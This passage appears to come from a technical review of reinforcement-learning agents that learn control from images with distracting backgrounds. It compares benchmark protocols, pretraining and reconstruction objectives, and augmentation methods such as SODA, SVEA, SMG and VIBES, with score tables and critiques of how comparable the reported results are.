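The bisimulation agent has done poorly elsewhere too. In the tests in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, it averaged 68 on the easy version of the Distracting Control Suite with moving distractors. That test used four training clips and four unseen ones, but it also changed the camera and colours, so the videos may not be the only cause of the low score. Even so, the agent's good results with natural video in 2020 are best read as evidence that it could learn with one particular grey video behind the robot.

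Protocols can also differ in ways unrelated to the background. RePo had done well on simulated robot-arm tasks in which only the scenery changed between episodes. When Becker and colleagues also varied the cube's starting position and the model of tap the arm had to turn, RePo had little success. If the cube always starts in the same place, an agent can learn to reach for it without finding it in the image.

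### Learning from recorded episodes

Agents trained with distractors usually have to learn from reward which parts of the image matter. Recorded demonstrations provide a stronger signal. In behavioural cloning, each recorded image is labelled with the action that the original controller took, and the network learns to output that action.

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of recordings with visual distractors. It covers three locomotion tasks (Walker Walk, Cheetah Run and the much harder Humanoid Walk) and seven mazes in which a four-legged robot has to reach a green ball. One maze is empty, three have a single obstacle and three have several.

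To make the recordings, the researchers first trained controllers on the simulator's true state, so distractors could not affect their behaviour. They then saved controllers at different stages of training:

- The expert is the first version to reach 95% of the final return.
- The medium controller reaches 50%.
- The mixed data come from eight versions between 0% and 50%.
- The random controller picks its actions by chance.

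In Walker Walk, the recorded episodes had average returns of 958, 514, 178 and 40. Each dataset contains a million steps, or 2,000 episodes in the locomotion tasks. The researchers chose this size because cloning did worse with less data, particularly on harder tasks and with distractors.

The locomotion recordings come in three versions: without distractors, with static distractors and with dynamic distractors. The camera and colour changes come from the Distracting Control Suite, but the backgrounds are scenes of falling objects, computer-generated with Kubric. In the mazes, the distractors are new colours and textures on the floors and walls. The test distractors are new to the agent but come from the same source as those in training.

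Ortiz and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent benefits from pretraining, in which its encoder first learns a general task from the recordings. They tested inverse dynamics, an autoencoder and three other kinds of encoder:

- State prediction estimates joint positions, velocities and the rest of the true state.
- DINO is an existing vision network that had already learned from photographs.
- Forward prediction estimates how the encoder will represent the next observation.

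They then froze the encoder and trained only the policy, by cloning. The table shows mean returns over 30 test episodes for agents that learned from expert recordings. Each cell gives the return without distractors, then with static and dynamic ones.

| Encoder | Walker Walk | Cheetah Run | Humanoid Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 948 / 932 / 913 | 861 / 493 / 329 | 587 / 103 / 82 |
| Inverse dynamics | 947 / 924 / 883 | 824 / 447 / 250 | 428 / 74 / 61 |
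| State prediction | 954 / 927 / 886 | 888 / 492 / 326 | 116 / 47 / 45 |
| Autoencoder | 932 / 529 / 294 | 543 / 194 / 228 | 57 / 14 / 13 |
| DINO | 594 / 75 / 33 | 254 / 3 / 120 | 36 / 8 / 9 |
| Forward prediction | 59 / 23 / 33 | 155 / 27 / 13 | 24 / 1 / 2 |
| True state instead of images | 960 | 890 | 780 |

Without pretraining, the walker kept 96% of its return under dynamic distractors, the cheetah 38% and the humanoid 14%. With no distractors, the humanoid scored 587 when learning from images and 780 when learning from the true state. Ortiz and colleagues describe the gap between the two as minimal, which is true for the walker and nearly true for the cheetah, but not for the humanoid.

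The walker's score of 913 is far higher than those in the easy benchmark of Stone and colleagues, where no agent exceeded 249 in Walker Walk with moving distractors. The backgrounds differ, and the camera ranges may too, so the gap between the scores does not measure the benefit of imitation. The gap is consistent with the result that Kim and colleagues obtained with masks, since imitation and masks both give the agent much more direct guidance than reward does.

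With dynamic distractors, agents that copied medium-skill recordings scored higher than agents that copied expert recordings in Cheetah Run (417 against 329) and Humanoid Walk (238 against 82). The researchers suggest that medium-skill recordings cover a wider range of situations. An expert rarely stumbles, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover. An agent trained only on those recordings may have nothing to imitate if a distractor causes it to misjudge its pose and make a mistake.

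### When pretraining helped

With a full set of expert recordings, pretraining gave no clear advantage over ordinary cloning. State prediction did slightly better than ordinary cloning on the plain Walker and Cheetah tasks, but no better with distractors and much worse on the humanoid. Inverse dynamics came closest to matching ordinary cloning overall. Ortiz and colleagues call the result surprising and do not settle on an explanation.

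The experimental design may partly explain this result. Pretraining and cloning used the same recordings, so pretraining gave the encoder no new examples. The encoder was then frozen, so it could not learn during cloning what it had missed in pretraining. Ordinary cloning, by contrast, trained the encoder and policy together, directly on the actions. Pretraining might do better if the encoder continued to train during cloning.

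DINO was also at a disadvantage because it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers padded the 64-by-64 recordings to that size, so the picture filled only about 8% of the input. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against large pretrained vision networks in general.

Another of their experiments shows that inverse dynamics and cloning are closely related. Inverse dynamics normally infers an action from two consecutive observations. When the researchers moved the second observation further into the future, the results improved and approached those of cloning. A distant observation gives little information about the current action, so the network has to infer that action from the current observation, as cloning does.

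Pretraining helped when expert recordings were scarce. The researchers pretrained an encoder on the full set of mixed recordings, then trained the policy on 20 expert episodes, or 1% of the expert data. This worked better than learning from the 20 episodes alone, especially with distractors. Adding the mixed recordings directly to the cloning data made the agent worse, because it then copied the poor actions too. Cloning and inverse dynamics worked about equally well for pretraining the encoder.

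Results in the mazes were similar. Ortiz and colleagues removed the green ball from the images and pretrained encoders on a million steps in which the robot headed for random, invisible goals. They then trained policies on only ten episodes, all with the same goal. The pretrained encoders improved performance, although the images had never shown where the robot was going. Earlier work had found inverse dynamics better than cloning for this kind of pretraining, but cloning did better here.

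### Which scores can be compared

Training protocols vary at least as much in recent papers as in older ones. *GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026), for example, replaces the background in each episode with a single still frame from Kinetics. The table lists this protocol alongside those of six other studies.

| Study | Backgrounds in training | Backgrounds in testing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang (2020) | Plain | Videos, all new to the agent | 84 × 84 pixels, 500,000 steps, 5 runs |
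| Stone and colleagues (2021), combined benchmark | 4 or 8 DAVIS clips | Not stated whether new | 500,000 steps, 5 runs |
| Becker and colleagues (2023) | Colour Kinetics, new choice each episode | Held-out Kinetics videos | 64 × 64 pixels, 1 million steps, 5 runs |
| Ortiz and colleagues (2024) | Generated scenes in recorded episodes | New scenes of the same kind | 64 × 64 pixels, 1 million recorded steps, 30 test episodes |
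| Li (2026) | Colour Kinetics | Not stated whether new | 1 million steps, 3 runs |
| Hiremath (2026) | One still Kinetics frame per episode | One still Kinetics frame per episode | 3 million steps, 10 runs |
| *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) | 4 DAVIS clips | 4 held-out DAVIS clips | 84 × 84 pixels, 500,000 steps, 5 runs |

The two studies that use DAVIS clips are the most closely matched, with the same six tasks, number of steps and easy difficulty. The 2026 paper prints scores from the 2021 benchmark beside its own. But its agents were tested on new clips, while the 2021 agents may have been tested on the clips they had trained on. If so, the 2021 agents had an easier test, and the printed scores understate the newer method's lead. This problem does not affect comparisons with the baselines that the 2026 researchers ran themselves.

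Stone and colleagues report standard errors, while the later paper reports 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. The same result for soft actor-critic in Ball in Cup Catch therefore appears as 366 ± 59 in Stone and colleagues' paper and 366 ± 116 in the later one.

Li and Becker and colleagues both use colour Kinetics videos and a million steps, but their results should not be ranked together. The main method of Becker and colleagues receives some joint positions and velocities directly as well as images, so it has less to infer from the cluttered picture than an agent that relies on the camera alone.

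Hiremath's scores are even less comparable, since the backgrounds are still and the agents train for six times as long as those in the DAVIS studies. The *DMC-VB* scores differ because Ortiz and colleagues tested each agent 20 times, once every 20,000 training updates, and reported the best result. Choosing the best of 20 noisy measurements raises the reported score, especially for agents whose performance fluctuates most.

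## Where perception breaks down inside the agent

A low return on a distractor benchmark shows that perception failed somewhere between the image and the action, but not where. The encoder may produce a different vector for the same pose when the floor changes. It may never have learned to represent the robot properly. Or the vector may still contain the pose, but in a form the actor cannot use. Some published explanations come from experiments on the suspected part of the agent, while others are guesses based on final scores.

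### One pose on hundreds of floors

Grigsby and Qi tested the encoder directly by rendering a single state in Ball in Cup Catch with hundreds of different floors and passing the images through trained encoders. The cup and ball were in the same place in every image, so an ideal encoder would have produced the same vector each time. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each number in the vector across the floors and averaged the results over five agents.

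The vectors varied much more for agents trained with random crop alone than for agents that also trained with network randomization, which changes image colours at random. New floors also ruined the crop-only agents' scores but barely affected the others'. Colour jitter gave very similar results in Cartpole Balance. These experiments are evidence that an unfamiliar floor disturbs the encoding and that training on random colours reduces the disturbance.

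The encoder's loss function rewards this stability directly. It includes the term

λ ‖e(o) − e(z(o))‖²,

where e is the encoder and z is whatever alteration the agent trains with. The term penalises any difference between the vectors for the original and the altered image. With random crop, z only shifts the picture, but with network randomization it also changes the colours. The weight λ is just 0.00001, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this penalty from the effect of learning to act on recoloured images.

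A small spread alone does not show that an encoder works, because an encoder that gave every image the same vector would have no spread at all. The agents' high returns rule that out here. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect denoising as giving images of the same task state the same vector, whatever the background, and images of different task states different vectors. Its denoising factor score measures how well an encoder filters out distractions, separately from the agent's return.

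A large spread in the floor test shows that the encoding changes with the floor, but not that it has lost the pose. A new floor might add the same offset to the vector for every pose. Another network could then learn to read the pose from the shifted vectors, but an actor trained without the offset would choose the wrong actions.

Grigsby and Qi also mapped where in the image the encoder's convolutional layers were most active. On the checkerboard floor used in training, the crop-only and colour-jitter agents both responded most strongly to the path of the ball and the nearest edge of the cup. When the floor changed to concrete, activity in the crop-only agent shifted from these areas towards the floor, but much less so in the colour-jitter agent. The maps fit the scores but do not prove what caused them, because later layers may discard strong activity before it affects the agent's action.

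Hansen and Wang noticed that their baselines relied on shadows, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report no experiment that removes only the shadow.

Grigsby and Qi's lighting test comes close to testing whether agents rely on shadows, since moving a light also moves the shadow. Their crop-only agent lost 5% of its return in Finger Spin and 13% in Hopper Stand, so it does not seem to have depended heavily on the shadow's exact position in those tasks. But the lights moved only within a small range, and the shadow still moves with the robot. The much larger loss in Cheetah Run could come from shadows or some other effect of the light. It is therefore still unclear whether agents rely on shadows, which researchers could test by switching shadows off in the plain task.

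### Learning what matters from reward

An encoder can also fail because its training signal does not pick out the robot. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, studied this on six DM Control tasks with driving videos from Kinetics in the background during both training and testing. They started from soft actor-critic and added two small networks, which they trained together with the encoder. One predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and action, and the other predicts the reward from that prediction. The added loss is

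‖s′ − P(s, a)‖² + (r − R(P(s, a)))²,

where s and s′ are the encoder's vectors for the current and next images, a is the action, r is the reward, and P and R are the two networks. The agent does not reconstruct images, use augmentation or compare pairs of images.

This simple agent earned almost as much reward with video backgrounds as without them, and clearly more than ordinary soft actor-critic. On average, it also did better than Dreamer, TIA and the bisimulation agent, but soft actor-critic with random crop beat it on all six tasks. The scores for TIA and the bisimulation agent came from earlier papers, so those comparisons are less reliable than Tomar and colleagues' tests of changes to their own agent. In those tests, replacing the agent's next-state prediction with a contrastive version lowered its scores, and a similarity loss borrowed from a successful Atari agent gave little or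 no improvement.

When Tomar and colleagues removed reward prediction, the representation collapsed, with the encoder mapping all observations to the same vector. This makes the next encoding trivial to predict, so the next-state prediction loss falls to zero. Reward prediction prevents the collapse because a constant vector cannot predict rewards that vary. The agent still learned something when both predictions were removed, so next-state prediction alone was worse than no added prediction.

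Performance also dropped significantly when the reward network was linear, although the representation did not collapse. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a linear predictor forces the encoder to keep only what determines the immediate reward. In a walking task, that might be the body's centre of mass, but choosing an action also requires the angles and velocities of the joints. Removing next-state prediction while keeping reward prediction reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, with the largest drop in Cartpole Swingup.

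Ordinary soft actor-critic receives the same rewards, but they reach its encoder through the critic. Early in training, the critic's targets consist mostly of its own poor guesses. Suppose an agent encounters the same pose in front of two different video frames and earns a reward of 0.5 both times. A reward predictor has the same target, 0.5, in both cases, so the background is no help in predicting it. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, the critic's target is

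r + γ Q(o′, a′).

If an untrained critic assigns the next images values of 10 and 14 because their backgrounds differ, then with a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99 the targets are 10.4 and 14.36. Training then pushes the encoder to represent a difference of almost 4, about eight times the reward, that comes entirely from the background. As the critic improves, its estimates should depend more on the pose, but by then the encoder has learned from many misleading targets.

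Tomar and colleagues offer this noise as an explanation but do not measure it. They have some indirect evidence, since training the next-state predictor to match the critic's value estimates made the agent do worse than the simple version, with or without reward prediction. Kim and colleagues also speculate that distractors add noise to the value estimates of TD-MPC2, which did poorly in their tests. The experiments show that reward prediction prevents collapse in this agent, but they do not show that noise in the critic is the main reason soft actor-critic struggles.

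The critic alone seems to provide too little signal even without distractors, and distractors seem to make this worse. Tomar and colleagues say the critic is enough when there are no distractors, but their added predictions improved returns on plain images too, and Yarats and colleagues' agent without reconstruction had barely learned to walk from plain images.

### Later tests of the simple agent

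Luo and colleagues tested nearly the same pair of predictions in the DeepMDP agent. They compared it with soft actor-critic and five methods that, like the bisimulation agent, learn distances between observations based on rewards and future behaviour. They used 14 image-based DM Control tasks with six kinds of background, as well as 20 tasks in which agents received the simulator's readings instead of images.

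The results support Tomar and colleagues' doubts about learned distances. RAP, the best method on images, uses a distance but also predicts rewards and next encodings. Luo and colleagues trained an encoder with the distance loss alone and found that this loss contributed only marginally to filtering out distractions, which they would not have learned from the full method's final score.

However, ordinary soft actor-critic was also a strong baseline, so the added predictions look less essential than they did in 2021. The backgrounds may partly explain this, since Luo and colleagues found that greyscale videos added little difficulty. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, also tended to improve return and denoising for every method, so encoder details can matter as much as the main training objective. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons, including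 Tomar and colleagues', report inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

They also found random pixel noise in the background challenging. In Zhang and colleagues' Atari experiments, noise hurt scores less than video did, so the relative difficulty of backgrounds varies with the agent and task.

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, found a related collapse in world models that learn from recorded episodes without reward. These models predict future encodings and use the predictions to plan towards a goal image. One of them, LeWM, has an extra loss meant to prevent collapse by spreading its encodings out in many directions. The researchers added two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task, in both training and testing. LeWM's success rate in Reacher was 7%, compared with a published 86% without the rectangles.

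To measure the collapse, Byrd and colleagues used the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the vectors along one of their main directions. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k. If it is all in one direction, the ratio is 1. They computed the ratio from 256 random frames of Reacher.

| World model | Participation ratio, plain | Participation ratio, two rectangles | Success rate, two rectangles |
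|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 | 2.24 | 7% |
| SMWM, trained with inverse dynamics | 3.71 | 1.00 | 10% |
| CF-JEPA, with separate controllable and uncontrollable parts | 42.3 | 12.9 | 48% |

A model with a low ratio can still be useful, since SMWM had a published success rate of 66% without rectangles at a ratio of only 3.71. Byrd and colleagues therefore also trained a separate network to redraw images from each model's vectors. The arm was missing from the images redrawn for LeWM and SMWM, even when the originals had no rectangles. It was visible in images redrawn from the controllable part of CF-JEPA's vectors. The missing arm is more direct evidence of lost information than the floor test, which shows only that the encoding moves.

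The researchers suspect that Reacher is especially vulnerable because its arm is thin and covers few pixels. SMWM tolerated more rectangles in PushT, where the agent pushes a block. Its success rate there was 86% with two rectangles and fell to 27% only with 64. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary the thickness of the arm.

In another task, where a robot arm moves a cube, SMWM still succeeded in 73% of trials with 128 rectangles. This is little evidence of how well it perceived the robot, because the controller accepted commands for the gripper's position and the agent needed only a usable encoding of the goal image. The success rate did not change when the researchers moved the camera so that the robot was out of view.

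The critic can also learn to predict value without learning useful visual features. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies robots that receive both images and readings of their own joints. When the critic learned only from its usual prediction error on successful demonstrations, it relied heavily on the joint readings and made little use of the images. The readings already showed how far the task had progressed, so the image encoder received little training signal.

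The researchers measured this by replacing one input at a time. Suppose the critic gives one moment a value of 20 and another a value of 60. If replacing the first moment's joint readings with those from the second raises the estimate to 56, the readings account for 36 of the 40 points, or 90%. The paper estimates this share over many pairs of moments, separately for the readings and the image. DM Control agents that see only images cannot take this shortcut, but researchers could use the same test to measure how much their critics rely on the background, by swapping the videos between two images and leaving the robots in place.

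### Reconstruction and small robots

Dreamer and similar world models use a stronger training signal, which requires their encodings to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. The usual reconstruction loss adds up the errors of all pixels, so a large background can contribute more to the loss than a small robot.

Suppose a robot covers 5% of a 64-by-64 image, or about 205 of its 4,096 pixels. If the model leaves the robot out, the error is 0.04 per robot pixel, or about 8 in total. The video fills the other 3,891 pixels, where the error averages 0.01 per pixel, or about 39 in total. Cutting the video error by a quarter reduces the loss by almost 10, which is more than the model would gain by drawing the robot. A model that lacks the capacity for both therefore achieves a lower loss by improving the video.

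A moving background also adds to the information that Dreamer's model must carry. Dreamer assumes that each image depends only on the model's current internal state. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* points out that this state must therefore carry forward any past information that helps to predict the pixels, whether or not it matters for control. With a video in the background, this includes which clip is playing and how far it has advanced.

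Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the reconstruction target directly by using masks to limit reconstruction to the relevant objects while leaving the agent's input unchanged. On six DM Control tasks with driving videos in the background, DreamerV3 failed every time when it had to reconstruct the whole image. With exact masks, it did about as well as without the videos, so the target must have caused the difference.

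One exception was Cheetah Run, where the agent with masks did worse than DreamerV3 on plain images. The mask included the cheetah but not the ground, and Kim and colleagues think the ground may matter for judging contact.

Errors in the masks had similar effects. When a segmentation model supplied the masks, it sometimes missed parts of the robot, and the world model learned to leave those parts out. Kim and colleagues trained the world model to predict the mask too, and ignored the reconstruction error wherever this prediction marked a pixel as relevant but the segmentation model did not. This raised the return from 486 to 619 in Cheetah Run and from 557 to 730 in Walker Run. Masking the agent's input as well as the target gave only 524 and 589, probably because the agent then couldn't see any limb the mask missed.

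Tomar and colleagues had already found the same pattern with their simple agent. Adding full reconstruction lowered its performance, while reconstructing the robot on a black background worked much better, except in Reacher Easy. This partial target also helped in Ball in Cup Catch, where reward is rare. As long as all rewards are zero, a constant vector predicts them perfectly, so reward prediction cannot prevent collapse.

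The newer *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* compares its method, VIBES, with a version that has the same architecture but whose objective includes image reconstruction. VIBES trains encodings to predict rewards and later encodings. The table shows mean returns over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals, on the easy version of the Distracting Control Suite with moving distractors.

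| Task | VIBES | With reconstruction instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 844 ± 95 | 144 ± 96 |
| Reacher Easy | 930 ± 12 | 360 ± 280 |
| Finger Spin | 670 ± 167 | 347 ± 164 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 696 ± 50 | 543 ± 72 |
| Cheetah Run | 489 ± 22 | 469 ± 11 |
| Walker Walk | 574 ± 56 | 639 ± 101 |
| Mean | 701 ± 29 | 417 ± 49 |

Reconstruction hurt performance most in Ball in Cup Catch and Reacher Easy, where the agent has to locate a small ball or target. It made little difference for the cheetah and the walker, whose bodies are larger. This fits the explanation based on image area, but the researchers describe it as an open question when reconstruction remains competitive. Cheetah and Walker also keep their opaque floors in this benchmark, so robot size isn't the only difference between them and the other tasks.

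If reconstruction fails because of limited capacity, a larger model should perform better. The same paper's robot-arm tests, with real indoor scenes in the background, suggest that it does. DreamerV3 with 0.7 million learned parameters scored 435 at lifting a cube and 105 at turning a tap. The version with 10.5 million parameters, whose encodings still tracked the room, scored 607 and 851. VIBES, with 3.3 million parameters, did not differ significantly from this larger model on either task.

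The backgrounds in these tests stayed still within each episode, and the researchers did not compare the two sizes of DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to distractors. Experiments have shown that the reconstruction target can cause failure. Limited capacity is also a plausible cause, but it is less firmly established.

### Does random crop work by removing the background?

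Tomar and colleagues argue that random crop succeeds in DM Control because the robot is always near the centre of the image, so cropping removes background and never removes the robot. They write that this "essentially amounts to not having background distractors". Flipping or rotating the image leaves all the background in place, and agents trained with these augmentations did only about as well as the simple agent without augmentation.

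The size of the crop makes this explanation doubtful. Random crop cuts an 84-by-84 window from a 100-by-100 image, so it keeps 71% of the pixels. Every window includes the central 68-by-68 area and any video visible around the robot there, so cropping removes only the outer part of the video.

Tomar and colleagues tested their explanation by moving the robot off-centre and, separately, by zooming the camera out so that more background remained after cropping. The table gives average normalised scores on Cheetah Run and Walker Walk for RAD, which is soft actor-critic with augmentation.

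| Augmentation | Standard view | Off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Tomar and colleagues say that the performance of random crop "drops drastically" in these tests. With the robot off-centre, it fell by 0.04, or 12%. With the camera zoomed out, it fell by 0.11, or 32%. The ± values are unlabelled. If they are standard errors, as in the paper's main graphs, the standard error of the first difference is

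√(0.14² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.16,

and that of the second is about 0.17. Both drops are smaller than their own standard errors. If the ± values are standard deviations over five runs, the standard errors are about 0.07 and 0.08, and even the larger drop is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The numbers point in the predicted direction, but they are too noisy to establish the claim.

Zooming out also makes the robot smaller, which could make the task harder with any augmentation. The score with flips fell too, from 0.27 to 0.23. The off-centre test is a better check of the explanation, and it produced the smaller drop.

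Other results are hard to explain by background removal. Random crop more than tripled soft actor-critic's return in Stone and colleagues' tests on plain images, which had no video to remove. It also gave the best results in Cartpole Swingup with videos, although the camera is fixed and the cart slides to either side of the centre.

Flipping may also do worse, whatever the background, because it makes a walker moving right appear to move left while the recorded action and reward stay the same. Flips and rotations had already slowed learning on plain images in Grigsby and Qi's tests.

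Removing some background may still account for part of random crop's advantage. Tomar and colleagues' explanation is reasonable, but so far its experimental support is weak. A fixed central crop would remove a similar amount of background without shifting the image at random. If the fixed crop helped agents as much as random crop does, the explanation would be much stronger.

### From encoding to action

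The actor may be unable to use the robot's pose even when the encoding contains it. The DM Control experiments described above do not isolate this fault. A further experiment could do so by freezing a trained encoder and retraining only the actor on images with distractors. If the return recovered, the encoder must have kept the necessary information and the original actor failed to use it in the altered vectors.

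Research on robots that imitate demonstrations has come closer to locating failures at this later stage. *What Matters, When?* (2026) divides a task into picking up an object, lifting it and placing it. With three other objects of the target's colour in the scene, the success rate for picking fell to 39.2%. After a successful pick, the robot lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a successful lift, it placed the object 95.5% of the time. The distractors interfered much more with choosing and grasping the target than with the movements that followed.

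The researchers also examined the decoder, the part of the network that turns visual information into a sequence of actions. In a standard policy called ACT, the decoder's internal states for picking and placing are normally well separated. With distractors, only 13.1% of that separation remained. The researchers treat this measurement as correlational, since the internal state can change when the policy fails without causing the failure.

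The researchers found stronger evidence by modifying ACT to receive an additional image crop showing the object that mattered in the current phase of the task. With mixed distractors, standard ACT failed in every trial, while the modified policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 12 of 20 on another. The crop showed what the target looked like but not where it was in the full image, so the policy still had to find it among the distractors.

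## How scores have risen and what the gains mean

Agents now score far higher on video_hard than they did in 2020. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a mean return over five tasks of 271 for SODA, the strongest of the first methods, and 797 for its own method, ACO-MoE. Better training explains much of the rise, but some of it comes from how later researchers re-ran SODA. ACO-MoE also trained on images from the benchmark itself.

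### SODA and its consistency loss

Strong image alterations prepare an encoder for unfamiliar scenes, but they also make the task harder to learn. In SODA, Hansen and Wang therefore train the actor and critic only on randomly cropped but otherwise unaltered images. After every second actor-critic update, a separate loss trains the same encoder on altered images.

For this loss, the encoder processes an altered image, and two small networks turn the result into a prediction ẑ of 100 numbers. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the plain image and supplies a target z\* of the same length. The consistency loss compares their directions:

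‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. At each update the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current encoder, so the target changes slowly.

The encoder could also bring this loss to zero by outputting the same vector for every input, but Hansen and Wang argue that reinforcement learning discourages this because the actor and critic share the encoder.

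SODA's usual alteration is random overlay,

(1 − α)o + αε, with α = 0.5,

where o is the plain image and ε is a photograph from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. When soft actor-critic learned its policy directly from images altered by random convolution instead, it scored 169 in Walker Walk on video_easy, far below the 606 it reached with random crop alone. SODA with the same convolution scored 635. The alteration was harmful only when the policy had to learn from it.

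### Letting the critic and actor see altered images

SVEA, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2021, does show altered images to the critic but keeps them out of the critic's targets. Its loss is

½ [Q(o, a) − y]² + ½ [Q(t(o), a) − y]²,

where t(o) is the altered image and y is the usual target, computed from the plain next image. Targets computed from altered images would differ between overlays, just as an untrained critic's targets differ between video backgrounds. SVEA uses the same target for both versions of the current image, so it teaches the critic to ignore the overlay.

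SADA (2024), by Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, extends this to the actor, which sees only plain images in SVEA. They found that SVEA's method suited changes of colour and texture but not changes of geometry, such as rotations. SADA alters the inputs of both the actor and the critic but still computes the targets from plain images.

World models need a further step, because an error in the first encoding carries over into every later prediction. In VIGOR, Park and colleagues alter the first frames strongly in half of each training batch and only slightly in the other half. The model predicts several steps ahead from these frames and is trained to match its predictions to the encodings of slightly altered later frames. A loss adapted from SODA keeps the encoder stable. When the researchers altered the whole batch strongly, the agent reached only 48% of VIGOR's performance on DM Control.

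### Pretrained encoders and learned masks

An agent can also use an encoder pretrained on varied images. PIE-G, which Yuan, Xue and colleagues published in 2022, uses the early layers of a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It keeps their weights fixed and trains the rest of the agent. These layers respond to edges and textures found in many kinds of scenes, so an unfamiliar background should affect them less than it would an encoder trained only on images of a checkerboard floor and a plain sky.

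Other methods learn which pixels to keep. SGQN, from Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), measures how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate and marks the most influential ones. It trains the critic to give similar estimates from the marked pixels alone, and trains another small network to find those pixels in an altered image. MaDi, by Grooten and colleagues, is simpler. It uses a small network to multiply every pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before the image reaches the encoder. The network learns these numbers from the critic's loss, without labels marking the robot.

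*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) applies the mask before the image reaches DreamerV3. The agent uses its previous internal state to predict where to look before it processes the new image. One loss rewards small masks. A second rewards keeping whatever helps to infer the agent's actions, because otherwise an empty mask would give the lowest loss.

SMG, the method in *Focus On What Matters*, uses two models, one for the robot and one for the background. Each redraws its part of the image, and a mask M combines them:

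redrawn image = M × foreground + (1 − M) × background.

Either model could learn to draw the whole image. To prevent this, SMG pushes the average of M towards a preset share of the image and trains the background model on images where the background is known. It makes these by using its own mask to cut out the robot and pasting the robot onto a random picture.

SMG also trains the foreground model to find the same robot, and the critic to give the same estimate, in plain and altered images. In tests on video_hard, removing the critic's part of this training lowered returns by 56% on average. Removing the target for the mask's size lowered them by 30%, and removing the background model's extra training lowered them by 23%. A good mask is evidently not enough if the critic's estimate still changes when the image is altered.

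### Keeping what predicts reward

VIBES, the method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, does not need a mask or altered images. It trains a world model whose encoding s should contain enough information to predict both the reward r and the next encoding. At each step it maximises

log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

The world model, p, predicts the next encoding from only the previous encoding and action. A second network, the adversary q, also takes the earlier images as input. If the encoding has lost something useful for predicting the next one, the adversary can still get it from the images and will predict better. For example, if p assigns the next encoding a probability density of 2 and q assigns it 4, the first two terms add up to log(2/4) ≈ −0.69. The encoder can reduce this penalty by keeping the missing information.

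An encoder that kept the entire history would also satisfy this objective, so the objective alone does not remove distractors. The pressure to discard them comes from the encoder's limited capacity. Its output is a vector of 50 numbers with a fixed length, and VIBES adds a fixed amount of noise to it, which leaves limited room for details of the video. The paper proves that its objective measures how much predictive information the encoding lacks, but it supports the claim that the encoder discards distractors only with experiments.

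### Scores on video_hard and color_hard

The table gives the average returns that Fang and colleagues list for Cartpole Swingup, Finger Spin, Walker Stand, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run. Hansen and Wang used the same tasks, except with Ball in Cup Catch instead of Cheetah Run.

| Method | Year | What it adds | video_hard | color_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 2020 | Small random shifts | 130 | 549 |
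| SODA | 2020 | Consistency between plain and altered images | 271 | 512 |
| SVEA | 2021 | Altered images for the critic | 426 | 646 |
| SRM | 2022 | Random removal of spatial frequencies | 239 | 616 |
| SGQN | 2022 | Mask based on the critic | 590 | 593 |
| SMG | 2024 | Separate robot and background models | 749 | 697 |
| FTR | 2025 | Segmentation, with adaptation to the test scenes | 762 | Not listed |
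| ACO-MoE | 2026 | Image repair and a mask, trained on image pairs | 797 | 806 |

The methods in the last two rows follow different rules from the others. FTR uses a segmentation model to select objects and trains for another 200,000 steps under the test conditions. ACO-MoE needs no adaptation at test time, but it has already trained on benchmark images. Of the listed methods without either advantage, SMG has the highest average in both settings.

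ACO-MoE loses less to video than the gap between its score of 797 and the maximum of 1,000 suggests. Its controller, a DreamerV3 agent, averages 786 on plain images in the four tasks for which Fang and colleagues report such scores. ACO-MoE averages 754 on video_hard in the same tasks, which is 96% of the plain-image average. In Finger Spin it scores only 490, but the controller scores only 543 without distractors. SMG scores 910 in Finger Spin with the video playing, so a better controller could raise ACO-MoE's score without any improvement in perception.

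The best listed scores for each task average 881 on video_hard. Walker Stand is nearly solved at 971, while the best score in Cheetah Run is 761. SMG scores only 303 in Cheetah Run on video_hard, but it does little better on video_easy, where the floor remains visible and it scores 348. Its agent may not have learned to run fast in 500,000 training steps, whereas ACO-MoE's controllers trained for a million.

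### Older methods score lower in later papers

The scores for the older methods on video_hard appear to come from *Focus On What Matters*, which reran the baselines with four seeds (runs from different random starting points). SODA did much worse in these runs than in Hansen and Wang's own. The next table averages only the tasks with scores from both papers: Walker Walk, Walker Stand and Cartpole Swingup for video_hard, and these three plus Finger Spin for color_hard.

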